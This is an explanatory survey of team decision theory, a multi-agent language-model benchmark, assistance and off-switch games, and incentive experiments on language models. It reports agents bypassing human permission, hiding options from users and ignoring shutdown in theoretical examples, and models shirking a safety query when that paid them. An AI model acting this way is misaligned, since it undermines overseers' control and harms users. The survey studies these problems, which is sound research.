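Suppose two agents plan the staffing of two shops that belong to one firm. Demand at the shops differs from normal by *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the agents change the staffing by *a*₁ and *a*₂. The firm's payoff is

2*a*₁*x*₁ + 2*a*₂*x*₂ − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q**a*₁*a*₂.

The last term appears because both shops draw on the same pool of workers, so extra staff for one shop cost more when the other shop needs them too. The number *q* measures the strength of this effect. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *q* lie between −1 and 1 so that the payoff is concave.

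If each agent sees only its own shop's demand, the first agent's best action is *a*₁ = *x*₁ − *q*E[*a*₂]. Demand at one shop reveals nothing about demand at the other, so E[*a*₂] does not depend on what the first agent sees. The second agent's best action has the same form, and both equations can hold only if both average actions are zero. Each agent therefore plays *a* = *x*. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules does better. The expected payoff is 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 = 2.

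If both agents see both numbers, they can solve *a*₁ + *q**a*₂ = *x*₁ and *a*₂ + *q**a*₁ = *x*₂ together. The first agent then plays

*a*₁ = (*x*₁ − *q**x*₂)/(1 − *q*²),

and the second does the same with the numbers exchanged. The expected payoff rises to 2/(1 − *q*²).

One-way communication also helps. If only the first agent reports its demand, the second can account for the first's action by playing *a*₂ = *x*₂ − *q**a*₁. The first agent then responds more strongly to its own demand, playing *a*₁ = *x*₁/(1 − *q*²). Its best rule changes, even though it has learned nothing new, because the second agent now knows more.

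| *q* | Neither agent reports | One agent reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.26 | 10.53 |

Each report adds *q*²/(1 − *q*²). Suppose a report costs 0.3. Both agents should send one when *q* is 0.5, since it adds 0.33, but neither should when *q* is 0.4, since it adds only 0.19. When *q* is zero, a report has no value, however surprising its content, because neither agent would act differently after reading it. Reports are also worthless if demand at the two shops always moves together, since each agent already knows what the other would report.

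### When one member's action changes what another sees

In the staffing example, the agents' observations depend only on demand. Hager and Durrant-Whyte (2013), in *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, call such a team static. They call a team dynamic if what a member observes also depends on what other members have done. Coding agents usually form a dynamic team, because they read files that other agents have edited.

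In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with two members and two steps that shows how much harder this makes things. Suppose *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first member sees *x* exactly and can shift it by any amount *a*. The second member sees *x* + *a* with random noise of variance 1 added, and has to guess *x* + *a*. The team wants to minimize 0.04*a*² plus the square of the second member's error.

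In a static team with a quadratic payoff and normally distributed uncertainty, the best rules are linear, so each member multiplies its observation by a fixed number. In this problem, the best linear rules give an average loss of about 0.96, and the team does much better if the first member moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. These shifts add an average loss of 0.40, but the second member can then tell the two values apart almost perfectly despite the noise, so the total stays at about 0.40. Later searches found rules with more than two levels that reduce the loss to about 0.17.

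The first member's action changes the number and also reveals it to the second member. A coding agent does something similar when it sorts messy records into a few standard categories, which makes them easier for the next agent to read. Radner's theorem doesn't apply to such cases because changing the first member's rule also changes what the second member sees. The expected payoff may then have several local maxima, and improving one rule at a time can end at one that isn't the best.

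### How hard is it to find the best rules?

A single controller that sees the full state of the world at every step faces a Markov decision process. A computer can find the best plan for this problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the controller sees only clues about the state, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists.

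Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for two controllers who share a reward but see different clues is NEXP-complete, assuming there are fewer steps than states. No polynomial-time method can solve this problem, because NEXP is provably larger than the class of problems such methods can solve. If a widely held conjecture is true, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

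The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square floor with a few types of tile, where only certain types may lie next to each other. The puzzle can be written down briefly, as the floor's width and the rules about neighbours. To turn it into a team problem, Bernstein and colleagues pick two squares at random and show one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other has seen. The team loses reward if the squares are the same but the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. The agents can be sure to avoid a loss only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole floor. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit.

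A single controller can summarize everything it has seen as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and plan from that belief. A team whose members have different information has no common belief to plan from. Each member's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen, so the plan has to allow for every sequence of observations they might have made. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in planning complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. The jump disappears if a communication channel makes all observations public.

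In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) show that when messages are free, instant and accurate, the team's problem is no harder than a single controller's. They also prove that, under these conditions, no communication policy does better than agents truthfully telling each other everything. Extra information cannot make the team do worse, because the team can always work out what it would have done with less information and do that instead.

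When messages can be costly, planning what each agent should do is as hard in the worst case as when the agents can't send messages. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) likewise found that communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems it covers. But some of those classes are easy to begin with, and the paper gives polynomial-time methods for certain teams trying to reach a specific goal.

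Other team problems become manageable when the agents are interchangeable. A hundred agents that can each be in one of two states have about 10³⁰ joint states, but if they are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 101 possibilities. Arabneydi and Aghdam use this to find the best of the rules that treat such agents alike, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of agents. Their method requires every agent to see how many of the others are in each state.

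Another method is to imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the members know. The coordinator gives each member a rule for using its private information, so the team's problem becomes a problem for one decision maker. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (Saldi, 2023) extends this method to continuous quantities. A model that writes instructions for sub-agents has much the same job as the coordinator, except that nobody has calculated the best instructions for it to give.

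### What language models lose by working in teams

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured how well eight language models do this job on 341 problems from twelve sources, including contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software repositories. For each problem, they identified a set of pivotal facts. Together these facts settle the answer, but if any one is missing, the answer is no longer certain.

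To find the facts, the researchers started from a reference answer and located the passages that its reasoning relied on. They then used a model to check whether these passages together supported the answer, and whether removing any one of them left the answer in doubt. GPT-5.5 also had to solve every problem at least once when given all the facts. Pairs of human raters later examined 20 of the finished sets. Both raters judged every set sufficient, and in 18 sets they also agreed that every fact was necessary.

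The software repair tasks needed a looser definition of a pivotal fact, because many different patches can fix the same fault. In these tasks, each pivotal fact describes a behaviour that a successful patch has to get right.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, a single copy of the model received all the pivotal facts and decided. In the second, each fact went to a different copy, and a coordinating copy questioned them one at a time and decided after 15 replies. The third was the same, except that each copy received documents containing its fact instead of the fact itself. In one tax problem, a copy either was told that George's payment was $5,012 or had to find the amount in an excerpt.

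The models' average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were split among copies than when one copy had them all. It was another 19.9 points lower when the copies had to find their facts in documents. The table shows the average success rates for six of the sources.

| Source | One copy, all facts | Team, one fact each | Team, facts in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
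| Banking regulations | 88.9% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Tax cases | 63.6% | 37.2% | 8.1% |
| Medical records | 79.3% | 44.8% | 12.5% |
| Questions about code | 49.2% | 34.8% | 8.2% |
| Software repair | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The averages include several small models, and the loss from splitting the facts depends heavily on the model and the task. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the legal problems when one copy had all the facts and 92% as a team. Its success rate fell much further in software, from 84% to 44% on questions about code and from 72% to 19% on repairs.

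The legal failures also include 280 runs, nearly all with two Claude models, in which a reply didn't follow the required format. If we count only runs that ended in a valid decision, splitting the facts lowered success on legal problems by 20.5 points instead of 25.5.

Teamwork explains only part of the drop in performance when agents receive documents instead of facts. In the tax cases, a single copy of GPT-5.5 solved 93% of the problems when it received the facts but only 40% when it received all the team's documents, a drop of 53 points. A team solved 91% with the facts and 22% with the documents, a drop of 69 points.

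### Which assumptions fail?

Park and colleagues match each of the two losses to an assumption that economists usually make. Theories of how to elicit private information, including the revelation principle, assume that participants know their private information and could report it if they wanted to. A copy that has received about 11,000 tokens of documents, 64 of which contain the pivotal fact, doesn't yet know that fact in this sense. The loss from documents occurs because this assumption fails.

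They attribute the loss from splitting the facts to the failure of a second assumption, that members can send and take in everything relevant. Very short messages lower the success rate. In one test on legal documents, increasing the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. But increasing the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

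The rest may come from a third assumption, that someone has already worked out the best joint rules. Nobody had done this for the models, which had to improvise what to ask, what to report and how to combine the answers. The theorem about free messages also assumes that the team makes the best use of the messages it receives.

Conflicting interests are not needed to explain any of these losses. The copies had the same task and score, and none could gain by withholding a fact. The experiment can't rule out that some models had other aims or left the work to others, but changing only the questions and messages recovered much of the lost performance.

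### Asking too narrowly

On 59 problems about company filings, two Qwen3 models did better when their copies spoke in turn than when a coordinator chose who would speak and asked each one a question. The advantage was 17.8 points when every copy had one fact, and 31.4 points when one copy had all the facts but one. The coordinator rarely overlooked anyone. In the second case, the copies with pivotal facts spoke 99.2% of the time. But the coordinator tended to ask about a single topic, and the copy with several facts reported only those that answered the question.

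Park and colleagues then replayed the coordinator's conversations with the same speakers in the same order but changed what the coordinator wrote. In some runs, they replaced its question with "It is your turn to contribute." In others, they added a list of the topics the speaker had evidence on and an instruction to report on each.

| What the coordinator wrote | One fact per copy | One copy has all facts but one |
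|---|---|---|
| Its own question | 65.5% | 37.3% |
| Its own question and the list of topics | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" and the list of topics | 74.3% | 70.9% |

In one problem, the coordinator asked a copy how a company recorded certain fees. The copy had five facts, which also covered an acquisition, taxes and pay. It reported two of them, and the team failed in all three runs. When the message included the list of topics, the copy reported all five, and the team succeeded every time.

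A coordinator can't ask for a fact it doesn't know exists. An open invitation works better because the copy that has the facts chooses what to share, which brings the team closer to the rule of telling the others everything. The researchers kept the order of speakers fixed, so they didn't test whether a coordinator that reacts to these fuller answers would do even better.

### Messages that do harm

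Telling everything can also make a team less successful. In 44 tax problems, the researchers gave all the pivotal facts to two copies and none to the others. All the copies wrote their messages at the same time, and a separate copy read them and decided. Averaged over GPT-5.5 and the two Qwen3 models, these teams succeeded 69.7% of the time. When the copies without pivotal facts also received documents, success fell to 22.5%, although nothing had changed for the two copies that had the facts.

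Park and colleagues tested whether the extra messages were causing failures by deleting the messages from copies without pivotal facts, leaving the other messages unchanged, and asking for a new decision. Success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. When those copies had received no documents, deleting their messages made no significant difference.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that extra information never hurts, because the theorem assumes that the team can ignore whatever doesn't help, and the copies that made the decisions evidently could not. The experiment doesn't show whether the length of the messages or their content misled them. It also doesn't offer an easy remedy, because the researchers knew which copies had the pivotal facts and a real coordinator would not.

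Members can help the decision maker by combining facts as they go. When researchers took the correctly reported facts from recorded conversations between Qwen3 copies and added the copies' correct inferences, success rose by 14.6 points for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger one. The gains were only 5.7 and 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 made the final decision instead, presumably because it could draw more of the inferences itself. The copies also built on each other's mistakes, but removing the sentences that did so raised success by only 1.3 to 7.6 points.

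### Training a team on its final decision

If nobody can calculate the best joint rules, a team might still learn good ones by trial and error. Park and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded only the quality of the team's final decision, as judged by GPT-5.5.

In one experiment, a coordinator and its sub-agents trained together on contract problems. Their average score on validation problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator also learned to question every sub-agent on every problem, up from 81% of problems, although the reward didn't depend on this.

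For comparison, the researchers trained another team in two stages, first the sub-agents with the coordinator fixed and then the coordinator with the sub-agents fixed. This resembles the search that can get stuck on date format B, but here it reached a similar score, 23.3%. The team worked quite differently, though. Its coordinator's questions averaged 48 words, compared with 12.5 for the jointly trained coordinator, and it left out at least one sub-agent in a third of the problems.

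The improvement didn't carry over to merger agreements, which neither team had seen in training. The jointly trained coordinator still questioned everyone, but the team's score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

Training worked better in a second experiment on company filings, where members received their facts directly and there was no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. On new problems with teams of four, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, but results varied considerably between training runs.

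More members spoke after training, but their discussions didn't always include more of the pivotal facts. On one set of validation problems, the share of pivotal facts mentioned rose from 38.0% to 53.9%. On the new problems with teams of four, the share stayed at 63.1%, and GPT-5.5 made no better decisions from the trained teams' discussions than from the untrained teams'. The trained teams reached a decision more often, which probably accounts for much of their higher score on these new problems.

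## Can a person and an AI be treated as a team with one goal?

The copies of a model in the last section all worked toward the same known task. When a person works with an AI system, often only the person knows what counts as success, and she may be unable to write it down in full. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to treat the two as a team anyway.

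In the model now usually called an assistance game, a human principal and an AI agent both receive the human's payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what she wants. She knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching her act.

Here the principal has the hidden information, θ, whereas in the usual principal-agent model the agent has it and the principal pays a rent to obtain it. The agent gains nothing by exploiting her, so no incentive constraint is needed, and the remaining problem is how to communicate θ to the agent.

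Planning is also easier than in most team problems, because θ is the only thing that one member knows and the other doesn't. The imaginary coordinator from the last section can therefore plan from a single belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

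### Why the human should teach

Suppose the pair makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The agent at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items of her choice while the agent watches. The agent then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly more valuable, so a human who ignored the agent would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that expects her to work this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the agent then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

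Once both sides understand this, the human makes one of each item whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth 51, the same as 51 of each. An agent that assumes people are simply doing the job as well as they can will therefore misread experienced users, who choose their demonstrations to teach it.

### Would the agent let someone switch it off?

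An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason.

Suppose an agent has an action in mind that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, and the agent doesn't. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the agent off. Acting at once yields

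0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

If the agent waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is 3.2 more than acting without waiting, and the gain equals the expected harm that she prevents. If she never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, so the agent never gains by disabling its switch. Nobody has to reward it for accepting shutdown, because it treats her pressing the switch as evidence that the action was bad.

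If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting yields

6(1 − ε) − 3.2ε = 6 − 9.2ε.

At an error rate of 10%, this is 5.08. It falls to 2.8 when the error rate ε is 3.2/9.2, or about 35%, at which point waiting stops being worthwhile. This limit is much lower for a more confident agent.

| Agent's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
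|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes the agent should not defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also find that if designers make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants, it defers more but becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

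The result also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. If the penalty were above 3.2 in the example, the agent would act at once even with a perfect judge. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for asking and for overseeing, so asking carries a penalty even when the human simply trusts the agent. Finally, the result assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. With other sources, the agent might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

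### What if the agent is wrong about what people could want?

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the agent defers only if its beliefs about the human are sound, but people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong.

In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead. An agent with this error still treats the human's orders as evidence about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is better whatever θ is, so it takes that action even if she orders it to shut down on the way.

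In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This average loss of 2.5 is more than the agent gains in all the other cases, so even with the best possible orders, the human can expect to lose about 1 by using the agent.

If shutdown is hard-wired, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent that bypasses the switch will cause the same losses as before. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the agent has no reason to remove, even if the rest of its design is wrong.

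Making the agent obey every order could avoid the problem, but *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* shows that an agent can do better than the human's orders only by sometimes departing from them. However, if the agent's model of the human's preferences omits something she cares about, the agent will keep making mistakes indefinitely.

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the agent obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model of the human predicts her orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey replies that this test can miss a fault in how the agent represents its own actions. For example, an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one may predict perfectly that the human will order "the action", and then always carry out the bad version.

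*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a more recent answer. In its example, a human and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants shape A, but the robot initially thinks there is only a 20% chance of this.

If the human places her block at the side, a robot that takes her action literally reasons that she would certainly do this for shape A and half the time for shape B. Its belief in shape A rises to

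0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still considers shape B more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she places her block on top instead, it puts its block at the side. She gets shape B either way, and the same happens whenever the robot's initial belief in shape A is below one third.

If the robot expects her to teach it, it instead reasons that someone who wanted shape B would have placed her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean shape A. She can correct this robot from any starting belief that gives both shapes some probability.

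This helps when the agent gives the right goal too little weight, but not when the right goal is missing from its list, as in Carey's example. It also requires the human to teach the way the robot expects. A user who wants shape B and hasn't thought about teaching will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build shape A. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* found the same weakness in another assistance game, where a mismatch between the human's code and the agent's reading of it could make the results arbitrarily bad.

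*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know everything the human has observed, and the human must never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed. These conditions are hard to meet, so they do more to support Carey's case for a separate safeguard than to rebut it.

### When the agent also knows something the human doesn't

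In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose payoff it shares.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, written for one of these versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

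| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for permission. With version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than under any other pair of rules. But when the code is old and the version is 2.0, the agent does something the human would have stopped if she had known what it knew.

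If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or the agent less can make the agent defer less often. Even a limited channel for messages can have this effect, because it may allow a better joint plan in which the agent sometimes acts alone. Better information never lowers the team's payoff, even when it makes the agent defer less.

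An agent with the right goal may also interfere with what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The agent knows which versions will work on her machine but cannot tell her, so it hides the others, and she picks one that works.

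If the agent can freely send messages to the human, it no longer has this reason to hide information. It might also hide information to learn the human's preferences from the choice she makes, but it has no need to if both can freely send each other messages.

Even when an AI can send messages to a user, human error can give it a reason to withhold information. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If she thinks the better setting is worth *u*, she picks it with probability *e*^*u*/(1 + *e*^*u*), so she errs more often when less is at stake. If she reads a full manual, she learns the exact values and gets 3.86 on average. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she values that setting at 4, chooses correctly more often, and gets 3.93 on average.

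These agents act for the human's benefit, but she would find it hard to tell them from agents that don't. A filtered list looks the same whether the agent removed packages that would fail or packages it didn't want her to use. Forbidding filtering makes misbehaviour easier to spot, though in the theory the operator loses some value by doing so.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to help people build houses in Minecraft without showing it the plan. The grid had 1,100 positions and ten block types, which allowed more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the agent both earned 1 point for each correct block change and lost 1 for each incorrect one.

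A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the agent's early guesses were usually wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the finished house and the human's next action, and chose the agent's actions by searching over possible future moves.

The method needs a model of how people behave. To build one, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people, trained a program to imitate them, and combined it with planning. This simulated human needed 245 block changes when building alone. With the new assistant, it needed 179 and completed slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced the number only to 241.

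Real participants also needed significantly fewer block changes with the new assistant than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other ones itself, treating the corrections as information about the goal.

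*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much those answers would improve its action. It asks only if this gain outweighs the burden of asking, much as the agent in the off-switch game waits for the human's decision only if waiting is worthwhile.

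REVOIR was tested on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for a user with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked.

In a second test, on ambiguous questions, the system could sometimes rely on the user to correct a wrong answer. With a small Llama model, only REVOIR responded by seeking less clarification overall. Ordinary reasoning models did not show this judgement. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification, apparently because it spent the effort improving its answer to one reading of the question.

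Language models played the users in these tests, so the results may not hold for real users. The tests show that an agent built to be unsure of the goal can ask useful questions and learn from corrections. These are the theory's more ordinary predictions, and neither project tested whether an agent would accept being switched off.

### Where does the shared payoff come from?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute AI misalignment entirely to missing information about what the human wants. This is true of an agent that pursues exactly the goal its designers program, but a model trained on rewards may learn to pursue a different goal, as the earlier cases of reward hacking suggest.

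An agent can be somewhat misaligned with the human and still defer to her. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example gains an extra *k* whenever its action goes ahead. Acting at once is then worth 2.8 + *k* to the agent, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 6 + 0.6*k*. The agent still waits as long as *k* is below 8, the harm a bad action does to the human. If she errs 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 5.4. However, nobody knows how to measure *k* in a trained model.

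A small change in the reward can also give the person and the AI different goals. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the Minecraft assistant only for its own block changes, to make learning easier. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from building.

One proposal is for developers to train language models in assistance games. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would no longer raise the assistant's reward, because the judge would know the real task. But the judge's score would also be a training reward, so the assistant could learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user.

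*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind assistance games: the agent's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The theory covers what follows from the second and third principles if the first holds, but not how to make the first hold. The team model therefore assumes the shared payoff that alignment has to produce.

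## Do language models respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

Principal-agent theory assumes that the agent has its own payoff, unlike in an assistance game, where it shares the human's. The principal influences the agent by changing how much each choice earns it. This works on an AI provider, which wants revenue. But a language model receives no money, and it isn't obvious that it dislikes effort or wants anything a principal could offer. Researchers have investigated whether models respond to incentives by telling them the payoff of each option and recording which one they choose.

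### Why splitting the output leads to idling

The most detailed of these experiments builds on a theorem from Holmström's 1982 article "Moral Hazard in Teams". The members of his teams share what they produce, but each bears the cost of its own effort. They therefore have no common payoff, unlike the members of Marschak and Radner's teams or the copies in *TeamGym*.

Suppose two agents work on a project. An agent that works puts in effort worth 0.6 and adds 1.0 to the output, which the two split equally. It gets back only 0.5, so neither agent works. If both had worked, each would have been 0.4 better off.

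No other way of splitting the output solves this. If only the total is visible, the agents' shares can't depend on who idled. So to keep both working, each agent's share must fall by at least 0.6 when output falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The two shares would have to fall by at least 1.2 in total, but output falls by only 1.0.

The argument is similar when effort varies continuously. If member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*Y*) of the output *Y*, it works until

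*s*ᵢ′(*Y*) × ∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is its effort and *c*ᵢ the cost of that effort. Efficiency requires ∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ), so *s*ᵢ′ would have to be 1 for every member. But when the members split all of the output, these slopes add up to 1. Selling the project, which solved the problem for a single agent, doesn't work here because only one agent can own all of it.

An outsider can help by paying the agents all of the output if it reaches 2.0 and keeping all of it if it doesn't. An agent that idles alone then loses 1.0 to save 0.6. This works because the agents no longer split all of the output between them in every case. However, if each expects the other to idle, neither will work under this scheme either.

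### Paying to warn someone else

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant turns this problem into a game for two language models. Each has a list of options with visible values, and one option is secretly unsafe. A model can either answer an easy question about its own list and earn 0.35, or pay to find out which option on the other model's list is unsafe and then post a warning. Finally, each model picks an option from its own list. It earns 0.15 for picking the most valuable safe option, and if both models do so, each earns another 0.50.

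In the standard version, each query deducts 0.10 from a model's payoff. Each model gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does, because the most valuable option on each list is the unsafe one. A model that queries alone gets −0.10. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if a model assigns at least a 90% probability to the other querying too.

If a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair still does better when both models query, but each model gains by leaving the querying to the other. The table shows how often three models queried when each was paired with a copy of itself.

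| Query cost | Best for the pair | Self-interested players | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both query | Both query, or neither | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 | Both query | Neither queries | 80% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.40 | Neither queries | Neither queries | 4% | 13% | 0% |

All three models queried less as the cost rose. At a cost of 0.25, Sol and Opus 4.8 queried far more often than self-interested players would, while Fable 5 almost never queried. These rates don't show why the models queried, since a model might do so to help the pair or because it misjudged its own interest.

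Many failures in this game also had nothing to do with incentives. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried 78% of the time, but only 9% of the possible warnings led to a correct final choice. Another open model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rarely followed the required format. An observer who saw only the final result could mistake this incompetence for shirking.

### Where should a self-interested model switch?

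To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the other player with a script that always queries and posts a correct warning. The model being tested therefore makes the right final choice whatever it does first, and its own query decides only whether the other player avoids the unsafe option. Avoiding it is worth 1.0 to the pair, and the tested model receives a share α of this. If a query costs *k*, the model gets α + 0.15 − *k* by querying and 0.35 + 0.15 by answering the easy question. It gains by querying when

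α > 0.35 + *k*.

With equal shares and a query cost of 0.25, this is the same as the example above. Querying costs the model 0.6 (the 0.25 query cost plus the forgone 0.35) and adds 1.0, half of which goes to the model.

Each model made 45 decisions for each of 67 combinations of share and cost. Three of the five models began to query more than half the time at a share close to the predicted one. The table shows the average error over nine query costs, and how often each model queried when it stood to lose, break even or gain.

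| Model | Average error | Would lose | Would break even | Would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 70% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | No switch | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the agent in the theory. They shirked whenever it benefited them, skipping a query that was always worth more to the principal and agent together than it cost. A 2025 economic model of peer monitoring, by contrast, assumes that AI workers never shirk.

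In separate questions, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 always identified which option gave them the higher payoff, so they did not query by mistake. Fable 5 typically explained that querying would leave it worse off, but that it would not trade the other player's safety for "a tiny private gain". A model may compose such explanations afterwards, but this one fits Fable 5's behaviour, since it usually queried even when its share was zero. At a query cost of 0.40, a rational agent would do that only if it gave the other player's payoff at least 75% of the weight of its own.

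The small average error for Opus 4.8 is misleading. It queried 15% of the time when querying would reduce its payoff by only 0.05, and 59% of the time when the loss would be larger. An agent that weighs its own payoff against concern for others should do the opposite, becoming less generous as the loss grows. Opus 4.8 also cited safety more often in its explanations when the loss would be larger.

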